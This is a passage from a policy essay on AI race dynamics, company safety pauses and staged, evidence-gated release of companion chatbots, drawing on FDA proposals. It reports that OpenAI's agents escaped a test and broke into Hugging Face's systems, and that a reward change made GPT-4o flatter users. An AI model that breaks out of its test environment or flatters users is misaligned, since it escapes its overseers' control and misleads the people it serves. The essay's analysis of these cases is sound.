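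China has not turned against companion apps either. A 2025 government policy called for developing them faster, as 董 and 汪 (2026) note in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They also criticize the new rules for using too simple a test of who is vulnerable, and suggest considering users' mental condition. The People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (2026) describes the rules' aim as a balance between innovation and safety.

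The example has limits. The rules have been in force for less than five months, and they may not keep determined teenagers away from chatbots, as Australia found with social media. Most fines are small, with fines for serious violations ranging from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $15,000) and a maximum of about $30,000 even when users are harmed. The company behind a successful app could pay that out of a day's income, though the authorities can also order the app to shut down. China's control of online speech also gives it reasons to regulate chatbots that other countries don't share.

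Chinese companies may also face fewer restrictions abroad. The draft did not cover products aimed at overseas users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. A country can still protect its own children by applying its rules to every app sold there, wherever the developer is based. Its companies then compete on equal terms at home, and can still sell to foreign children if foreign governments allow it.

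The China argument is stronger against a rule that made every general assistant pass a year-long trial before anyone could use it. Programmers, scientists and companies would have to work with older models, and developers would lose much of the income that pays for research. The strength of the argument against regulating a particular product therefore depends on how much that product contributes to the country's lead.

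### When talk of a race creates one

In the stag hunt, A races once it thinks the chance that B will slow is below one half. Public statements can push A's estimate that low. If American leaders keep saying that China will never slow down, Chinese leaders may conclude that the United States has decided to race, and race themselves. The prediction then comes true, even if both sides would originally have preferred to wait. *AI race*, a reference entry written for the effective altruism movement, warns that public talk of a winner-takes-all contest can hinder cooperation and make conflict worse.

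This has happened with other technologies. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States built up its arsenal partly in response. Reconnaissance satellites later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles ready to launch. But if a race is real and its payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, a country that stops talking about its rival still has a reason to speed up.

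### Caution as a selling point

A company may also benefit from being careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, then uses competition for staff, customers and good publicity to make others copy it. The phrase doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

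Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a practice like this, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In Askell and colleagues' terms, a good reputation lowers a company's exposure. If slowing alone gave A 1.5 instead of 0 in the first table, A would slow down even when B raced.

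This account comes from a chief executive with a company to promote, and he gives no figures for how often the method worked. He also admits that although a leading company has more influence over the others, pushing ahead to gain that influence speeds everybody up. He does not think the method makes a pause possible, and he considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first.

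The race to the top should work best for practices that outsiders can see and care about. An engineer choosing between job offers can ask whether a company tests its models for dangerous hacking skills, but a lonely user can't see which chatbot will leave them with fewer friends in three years, and may pick the worse one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people compare three unlabelled chatbot styles, slightly more than half chose the flattering one. Schools and parents are more promising customers, because they choose on behalf of children and can ask for evidence. A developer that had studied teenagers for a year could advertise the results, and its rivals would have to explain why they had none.

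### Rivals as an excuse

Leaders may also blame a rival for their speed when they want to move fast anyway. Outsiders can't tell from a product launch whether a company is racing out of fear or for profit, and most executives probably have both motives.

A company's response to a common rule is better evidence of whether it would prefer to wait. If it would, it should welcome a rule that makes everyone wait, since that removes the danger of being the first to do so. A company that objects to any binding rule, including one its competitors would have to obey, can't blame its speed entirely on them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped with the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, Axios reported. This is some evidence that OpenAI would prefer to wait, but a company risks little by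 endorsing a rule that seems unlikely to pass, and a large one might favour a rule because smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply.

A developer can take some precautions whatever China does, such as setting an age limit, testing a new personality for signs of dependence, or letting outside researchers study its data. Some of these steps would drive away users, so competition could still discourage them. But the losses are much smaller than those from halting a frontier model, and a company that refuses even these steps has a weak claim that the race leaves it no choice.

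## What companies have done when caution and speed conflicted

If slowing down while competitors don't hurts a company as much as executives say, companies that have tried it should have lost customers, staff or investors. Since 2019, several developers have held back a model or stopped a training run, while others have released products hastily or loosened their own safety rules. They have published few figures on the losses from these choices, so the evidence is mostly dates, stated reasons and what happened next.

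### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

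OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and the small sample of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery. OpenAI gave the good user ratings more weight than its testers' unease and released the update.

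OpenAI already knew that emotional effects were worth measuring. A month earlier, it and MIT had published the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which measured dependence on ChatGPT. But OpenAI had not yet made such research part of its pre-launch checks. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

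OpenAI did not blame a competitor, and competition would have been a poor excuse because a developer can test a model for flattery in a few days, using thousands of questions, and a rival would gain very little from so short a delay. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over personality problems even when users rate the new version highly. That is a useful change, but it does not address how users are doing months after the release.

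### Shorter tests

Competition seems a more likely explanation for some other decisions. In 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed important safety tests of the original GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI announced the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's new models, compared with six months for GPT-4.

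OpenAI's revised policy says that the company can now improve and release models more often, and therefore needs automated tests that keep up. This is reasonable for hacking skill, which a program may be able to measure overnight, but automation can't shorten a study that has to follow users for two months. The longer tests of GPT-4 didn't follow users either, so the shorter schedules didn't reduce the time spent studying long-term health.

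### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before the company releases a model that could help cause a disaster. If a rival releases such a model without comparable protection, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm the rival's release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

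Critics singled out the phrase "we may adjust our requirements" in a shorter summary OpenAI published, Fortune (2025) reported. The summary listed the same conditions, so the clause is less permissive than the phrase suggests. Its weakness is that the standard for OpenAI's safeguards depends on those of the less careful company. If that company kept lowering its standards, OpenAI could lower its own and still be the more protective of the two, as long as it judged that the overall risk had not meaningfully risen.

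The clause has almost no bearing on users' health, because the framework has no requirements in that area that could be relaxed. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and the harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable". A permanent loss of social skills in a generation of children might qualify as irremediable, but a slow rise in loneliness would not be instantaneous and might well be reversible. OpenAI says it studies emotional well-being separately.

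In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its safety framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest level of danger. On 7 August 2026, it found that a model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI was still planning the update, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework in *Path to Astra*.

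Anthropic at first made a stricter promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it committed to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. A 2024 revision added an exception much like OpenAI's. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that it would then add little to the total risk.

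In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the unilateral promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This is the clearest case of a company weakening a written safety commitment and giving competition as the reason. Like OpenAI's framework, the policy covers catastrophes and sets no limit on harm to a user's mood, friendships or skills.

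### Models held back from the public

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, publishing a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it looked for signs that people were using the text generator for propaganda or spam, and found no strong evidence of misuse. In August, two Brown University graduate students published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI sold no product based on GPT-2, so waiting cost it little money. The students' copy limited what the last three months of the delay could achieve.

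Anthropic may have given up much more by delaying its first model. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. By then ChatGPT was famous, and it still has far more users than Claude.

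Nobody knows how much of ChatGPT's lead Anthropic would have won by going first. The delay didn't ruin the company, which was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). But this is only one case, and a biased one, because we would probably not hear from a start-up that waited six months, ran out of money and closed.

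On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company offered it only to selected organizations, including Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools. It promised them up to $100 million worth of free use. About a week later, OpenAI copied part of this approach by restricting a cybersecurity model of its own to vetted defenders.

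Anthropic's motives may have been mixed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics saw such startling announcements as business strategy. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is. The expense of running a very large model is another reason to limit access. These motives don't rule out the security reason, but they mean the decision probably cost Anthropic less than the lost sales alone would suggest.

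### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. It immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then let work resume task by task. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

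*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) makes clear that the pause was partial, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that OpenAI did not freeze development. The company kept releasing products. On 6 August, between the breach and the statement about the pause, it announced a new default model for free users. It released Astra within a month of finding that the model might be Critical.

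The company cited "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models being monitored. The two-week pause lasted about 4% of a year, while the monitoring is ongoing, so the monitoring may cost more than the pause.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop. In *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, Albergotti (2026) argues that safety is part of the product, because customers won't rely for long on agents that hack other companies. Such harm costs the developer money at once, whereas a gradual loss of friendships among its users does not. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes voluntary slowdowns will be common until developers share safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

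### Anthropic's six-week delay and its share price

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision and that he wanted "a higher standard of safety". The company will use the time to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment, which is how reliably they act as people intend.

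Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the software that detects misuse, and it gave no fixed length for this pause. The six-week delay is separate and applies to training, although *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a delay in public release.

As a third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable, though staff may use it for safety and security work during that time. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments and does not promise to keep them permanently. So Anthropic did delay a model nine months after dropping its promise to pause,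 but outsiders have no assurance that it would do so again.

Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, it would lose half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese developers. The real loss should be smaller because other research continues. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety work, after moving dozens earlier. That could slow Anthropic for longer than the delay does.

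Even so, Anthropic is moving fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a CNBC interview that Huamani quotes, Amodei compared AI's acceleration to going from 60 miles an hour to 200, and said Anthropic might choose to drive at 90, which is still 50% faster than 60.

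Investors didn't appear to mind the delay. Reuters reported that the shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. They had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before, according to Parekh. The shares closed at $106.45, up 15.9% on the day.

The delay did not necessarily make Anthropic more valuable, because other things could have affected its share price. Amodei published a long plan for regulation at the same time. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way of defeating encryption, and some investors may have taken them as a sign that its models were strong. The shares were less than two weeks old, and new stocks often swing widely in price.

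The rise makes it less likely that investors saw the delay as a disaster. If the delay alone had reduced the price by 5%, everything else would have had to raise it by 22% for the stock to close where it did (0.95 × 1.22 ≈ 1.159). That is possible, but a smaller drop seems more likely. Investors may also have regarded six weeks as trivial, in which case their reaction doesn't show how they would treat a delay of a year. The announcement is too recent to tell whether rivals will match it.

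### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI came closer than the frontier developers to slowing down for users' health, but only after a boy in Orlando had died and his mother had sued. She filed the lawsuit in October 2024, and other families followed. The company first introduced a separate model for teenagers and gave parents weekly summaries of their children's activity. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company planned to reduce.

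Character.AI said that regulators and news reports had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if filters blocked all harmful content. That concern is about prolonged use itself, and no other case here comes as close to the argument for long-term testing. But the company also faced lawsuits, and the day before its announcement two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these led to its decision. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its own AI characters the same month, so at least one large competitor did not take in the young users Character.AI had turned away.

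Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban, as Futurism (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. State officials then objected to the sale of people's conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says that the service will continue and that the buyer will not receive the accounts and data of under-18s.

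The ban on under-18s is unlikely to have caused the company's failure, though an executive could present the case as proof that caution kills companies. The company had said that under-18s were less than 10% of its users. If they brought in as much money per person as adults, banning them would have removed less than a tenth of its revenue, while the auction price was about 97% below the company's valuation of over $1 billion. The comparison is rough because the valuation was for the whole company, while the auction price was for what it had left to sell in bankruptcy. The ban could also have done more damage than this estimate suggests if teenagers used the service most heavily or attracted their friends to it.

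Other causes of the company's failure look at least as important as the ban. Google hired the founders and part of the research team in 2024, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The lawsuits were expensive and damaged the company's reputation, and general assistants such as ChatGPT got better at role-play, the company's specialty. The lawsuits may also have caused both the ban and part of the financial trouble, so the two would appear together even if the ban did no harm. One could just as easily argue that the company failed because it became careful three years too late.

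### How much restraint had to do with health

The delays and limits differ widely in length and purpose.

| Decision | Length | Main stated reason | Cost made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 9 months | Misuse | None |
| First Claude model, 2022–23 | About 6 months | Uncertain safety | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | No general release planned | Hacking | Up to $100 million in free use |
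| OpenAI's training pause, 2026 | 2 weeks; largest run longer | Security and loss of control | 20% more computing on monitored work |
| Anthropic's pretraining, 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Security and alignment | None |
| Character.AI's under-18 ban, 2025 | No end date | Effects on teenagers | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone for weeks in 2026 and remained among the leaders, so the cases in the table contradict the claim that a company cannot slow down alone at all. They don't show how much a company would lose in a long slowdown. Companies choose when to wait, and they are likely to do so when waiting would set them back little or when carrying on would be dangerous for them too. No leading developer has stopped for a year while its rivals continued.

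The reasons in the table mostly concern attackers, thieves and models that escape control, but companies can evidently also restrict a product to protect its users' health when the public, a court or a regulator is watching. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, partly because of the danger to mental health. In August 2026 it offered ChatGPT for Teens, a version that, according to a Fortune headline, "doesn't talk about sex or suicide and gives you homework help instead". Character.AI and Meta gave up some teenage users altogether.

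No company in these cases held back a product until a study had followed its users for months. OpenAI judged its update by the model's replies. Character.AI acted on concerns and did not say what findings would lead it to let teenagers back in. Pressure can also come from users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many people complained of losing a companion that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o the following February. A company that studies attachment could treat such complaints as a warning, but they also come from customers it could lose.

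The clearest examples of waiting for evidence about users come from universities. Dartmouth's researchers tested Therabot in a randomized trial before offering it widely, and the University of Maryland kept its study assistant on hold after an unclear result. Universities have ethics boards that review research on people, and neither university had investors waiting for revenue or a rival about to take its users.

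## Releasing AI in stages as evidence comes in

A university or company that waits for a study still has to decide what result would be good enough. If it decides after seeing the results, it can justify going ahead with almost anything. An evidence gate prevents this because somebody writes down the passing result before the study begins.

### What an evidence gate has to specify

"Test companion chatbots for a year before release" is too vague to work as a requirement, because a company could meet it by following twenty of its happiest users. A usable rule has to specify eight things.

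| Part | What the rule settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Which products it covers | Chatbots that keep up a friendship or romance |
| Population | Who may use the product after it passes | 13- to 17-year-olds |
| Outcome | What researchers measure | Depression scores, time with friends |
| Threshold | Which result passes | Any worsening is smaller than 0.15 standard deviations |
| Duration | How long people use it first | 12 months |
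| Stopping rule | What ends the study early | Clear harm at a quarterly check |
| Responsibility | Who runs the study and who pays | A university runs it, the company pays |
| Updates | Which changes need a new test | A longer memory, but not a bug fix |

The wording of the threshold affects whether companies have a reason to run large trials. Suppose a rule lets an app through if its trial finds no statistically significant harm. With only 100 teenagers in each group, an app that worsened depression by 0.15 standard deviations would pass about four times in five, because the trial would usually miss a harm that small. Companies would then have a reason to run small trials. If a company must instead show that any harm is smaller than 0.15 standard deviations, even a harmless app would fail a trial with so few teenagers about four times in five, so the company has a reason to pay for a larger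 one.

When a staged release follows a fixed schedule, the small early groups may help engineers catch faults, but the final launch doesn't depend on evidence unless some finding would oblige the company to stop.

In *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter model for hospitals, with four phases. Developers first validate each tool separately. The system then runs silently, so staff can compare its advice with what doctors did without affecting any patient. In the third phase, doctors use the advice in a study but keep the final say. The fourth phase is monitoring, with preset triggers for suspending or retesting a tool. Before each new phase, the hospital needs acceptance criteria, named people in charge and a way to go back.

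Xu and colleagues have not yet shown that this plan improves care. A companion chatbot also can't run silently, because its effect on a teenager comes from the conversation.

### Proposals modelled on drug and device regulation

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026) proposes regulating companion chatbots much as the United States regulates drugs and medical devices. She describes three layers of harm. Companions lack guardrails, so some encourage self-harm or engage in sexual role-play with minors. Companies also design them to flatter users and seem human so that people keep chatting. Finally, companions may keep children from learning social skills and weaken the skills adults already have.

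Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot stays within its guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. Bernstein would have them consider the software's effect on health instead, which would extend regulation to apps sold as entertainment.

Bernstein considers recall the most urgent power because many AI companions are already on the market. A regulator could withdraw a chatbot that lacked guardrails, used addictive features or reached minors without adequate safeguards, and the company could bring it back after fixing it. She expects regulators to force few recalls. Car makers usually recall faulty cars voluntarily, knowing the government can force them to, and a software company can often repair its product with a remote update. Companies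 would also have to report harm and changes in use, such as changes in the hours people spend with a companion.

Bills to ban AI companions for minors would let a company return with a chatbot redesigned not to act like a friend, so Bernstein is partly right that they are really recalls. But a company that believed its companion helped lonely teenagers would have no trial it could pass to prove it, and a system of evidence-based release has to offer one. Bernstein also sets no thresholds. Nobody can prove before launch that an app will never displace a friendship, so a regulator would have to turn that requirement into something measurable, such as hours a week spent with friends.

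*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, examines which of the FDA's methods might suit AI. It concludes that approval before sale works best for a finished application, because a regulator can check whether it is safe and effective for a particular use. Nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a general model that thousands of products depend on. For those models, AI Now would at least require clear documentation, including details of the training data.

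AI Now also found that a regulator has the most power just before a product goes on sale, when the company can't earn anything without approval. Once a drug is in use, the FDA has less power to act and a weaker record of doing so. This is a reason not to rely on recalls as heavily as Bernstein does. The institute adds that regulators should demand evidence of benefits as well as safety, because otherwise they can't judge whether a risk is worth taking. For example, the maker of a companion app might have to show that the app relieves loneliness for more than one evening.

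The most detailed plan is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026. It covers only medical devices, not general chatbots such as ChatGPT or companion apps sold as entertainment. The agency asked for comments by 19 October and stressed that the paper was neither guidance nor a change of policy.

The FDA would judge risk on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists its four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. Advice about a cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high. Software for patients may rank higher than software for doctors because patients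 are less able to spot a mistake.

The tests before sale resemble how doctors qualify. A company would first run benchmark tests on the finished product, not just on the model inside it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies win approval, lists ten areas to test. They include recognizing emergencies, expressing uncertainty and staying within the software's role during a long conversation. Missing an emergency would count as a fault, and so would sending every patient to hospital.

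The company would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. It could test the software on past patients' data, use it in a clinic with its answers hidden, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its work on real cases, or run a prospective study, which follows patients as they use the software. The FDA doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study, and it has asked how many patients such studies should include.

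Once the device is on sale, the company might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of the device's output and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) singles out this possibility as notable.

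Most of these checks examine the software's answers. A therapy chatbot could pass them without anyone learning how a year of use affects its patients, unless the FDA required a long enough prospective study. Firm rules may also take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later.

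### A companion app for teenagers

Suppose a company wants to offer a companion app to 13- to 17-year-olds. It would first test the app on simulated teenagers, and an outside laboratory would repeat the tests. The nonprofit Common Sense Media has announced the Youth AI Safety Institute, which could do the outside testing. In *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, Bruce Reed (2026) compares the institute's work to crash-testing cars. The institute will set standards, test the AI products that children use most and publish the results for parents.

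Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are among the institute's funders, so it will have to show that it can criticize their products. Reed describes its job as evaluation, not regulation, and a bad score would not block a product unless a law or an app store required it. A laboratory can quickly test whether a chatbot discusses suicide methods with a user who claims to be 14, but it takes longer to find out whether real 14-year-olds who use the chatbot drift away from their friends.

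If the app passed, the company could move through three stages. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Users and length | Condition for moving on | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 supervised volunteers for 8 weeks | Fewer than 25 average over three hours a day | The app encourages self-harm or sexual talk even once |
| 2 | 5,000 teenagers in a randomized trial for 12 months, half with the app | Any worsening in depression or time with friends is smaller than 0.15 standard deviations | An independent board finds clear harm at a quarterly check |
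| 3 | 100,000 monitored users for 12 months, with another 100,000 applicants waiting | The stopping rule has not applied | Users have at least 40 more hospital admissions for self-harm than the waiting group |

With 500 users, researchers would almost certainly see a problem that affects one teenager in 100 but would have only about a 40% chance of seeing one that affects one in 1,000. They could discover that the app turns conversations sexual or begs users not to log off. Because this stage has no comparison group and lasts only eight weeks, they couldn't tell whether the app made anyone lonelier.

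The randomized trial could answer that. If 30% of participants left, 1,750 would remain in each group. A harmless app would then meet the depression threshold about 99 times in 100. An app that worsened scores by 0.15 standard deviations would meet it only two or three times in 100, but one that worsened them by 0.1 would meet it nearly a third of the time. Reducing that risk would require a stricter threshold and more teenagers in the trial.

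The trial would miss most rare crises. Some people in the comparison group would use other companions, which would hide part of any harm the products share. The board needs a strict standard for its early checks. If it looked at the results four times and applied the usual 5% standard each time, a harmless app would have about a 13% chance of showing a "significant" difference at least once.

In the last stage, the company would choose its 100,000 users by lottery from 200,000 applicants. With families' consent, researchers would compare the hospital records of applicants who got the app with those of applicants who didn't. Suppose 20 in 10,000 teenagers normally go to hospital for self-harm each year, or about 200 in each group. If the app raised admissions by 30%, the chance of triggering the stop would be about four in five. That chance would fall to about one in six if the app raised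 admissions by 10%, which would still mean about 1,000 extra admissions a year among 5 million users. The company would therefore have to keep monitoring after general release.

No stage would show whether someone who started at 13 finds it harder to make friends at 20. The 100,000 users would also be spread across many towns, so researchers would learn little about a school where nearly everyone has a companion. Volunteers whose parents agree to a trial may be better supported than other teenagers, and the most troubled teenagers might get the app only after it had passed the trial.

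### Many uses and frequent updates

A general model has no single use to test, so AI Now proposes regulating the application, here the companion app rather than the model behind it. But teenagers can also start confiding in a chatbot meant for homework help, and Bernstein notes that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI already have companion features.

The technology policy think tank ITIF makes the opposite complaint in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), objecting that most American bills fail to distinguish companion chatbots from general ones. One bill supposedly about companions would have covered ChatGPT and Siri, though its sponsor has since introduced a version with separate categories.

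A regulator could avoid both problems by looking at a product's features and how people actually use it. For example, if more than a stated share of teenagers' conversations with a general chatbot were personal or romantic, the chatbot might need to pass the gate. Its developer could then run the trial or turn off those conversations for minors, while homework help continued. Companies can estimate such shares, since OpenAI has already published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

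Updates are harder to deal with. The FDA is considering rules that range from having a company record a change in its own files to requiring approval first. It already accepts "predetermined change control plans", in which a company lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test them.

A company that makes an AI companion app could sort its updates the same way. Fixing a bug would need no new test. Replacing the underlying model would mean repeating the laboratory tests and running a trial of a few weeks. Adding a voice or a longer memory would mean repeating the year-long trial.

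Many apps run on another company's model, which may change without notice. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that device makers rerun their tests every night. Nightly tests could catch a change in the software's answers within a day, but not a change in how the software affects users. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information, including commitments to announce updates, but acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

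### Children in trials, and who pays

A trial of a companion app exposes children to a product that might harm them, but so does selling it. Bernstein points out that while regulators wait, every user is effectively a test subject, and nobody supervises them or agrees in advance when to stop. A trial can also recruit only teenagers who have asked for the app and have their parents' consent, then decide by lottery who gets it first. If an ethics board considered the app too dangerous for 500 supervised volunteers, selling it to millions would be hard to defend.

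Small companies may struggle to pay for the trials required before wider release. At an assumed $1,000 per participant, the 5,000-person trial would cost $5 million, about a sixth of what a buyer bid for Character.AI's whole platform. OpenAI could easily afford that, so the requirement could protect large companies from smaller competitors. AI Now acknowledges that the FDA's rules have had this effect in the drug industry.

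Testing in stages reduces the cost for small companies, because one with a few hundred users has to pay only for the first stage. Several small companies could also share a trial of a common feature, such as memory. Public money is another possibility. ITIF wants Congress to fund studies of how AI companions affect children, which would also keep the companies that sell them from controlling the research.

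If companies pay for the research, they shouldn't choose the researchers or have a say in the regulator's budget. Drug makers' fees help fund the FDA's reviews, and AI Now warns that the agency is weaker because it has to account to those companies for its spending. If an independent body distributed the money from a fixed levy on revenue, a developer would have less influence over the people judging its app.

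ITIF objects more broadly that restrictions would cut teenagers off from something useful. It opposes banning chatbots for minors and checking every user's age, and prefers parental controls and a setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's. It cites a Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice. Many young people have no therapist nearby. ITIF also fears that vague legal definitions of "harm" would lead companies to block helpful conversations about suicide or eating disorders.

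A measured outcome with a numerical threshold is much less vague than a general duty to prevent harm. The loss of benefits is a stronger objection, and the best way to limit that loss is to keep the restriction narrow, so that a 15-year-old can still ask a general chatbot about an eating disorder. A trial could also show that AI companions help. ITIF thinks policymakers may lose benefits if they act before they have enough data, while Bernstein would keep products off the market because of the same uncertainty. They disagree largely about who should bear the risk until the studies are finished.

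### A petition to replace approval with monitoring

In October 2025, the medical software company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let companies skip some reviews. Makers of moderate-risk devices normally go through a process called 510(k), showing that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under the petition, a company that had cleared one radiology AI product could release others of the same type without a new application, as Carey explained in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. In return, the company would monitor the new products in use and train the doctors who used them.

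The company argued in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that regulation was keeping useful tools from patients. It cited a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and said AI assisted with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe or Asia.

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, for reasons Carey describes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency argued that one clearance doesn't prove a company will develop its next product well. In one category of this software, it had initially put on hold every application that it cleared over several years, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of these applications came from companies that already had an earlier product on the market. The petition also gave the FDA no way to evaluate each company's monitoring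 plan.

The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would easily notice a product's mistakes. If software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, a doctor often can't tell whether the alarm is false without a biopsy. The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption would have let entirely new products, not just small improvements, into clinics without review.

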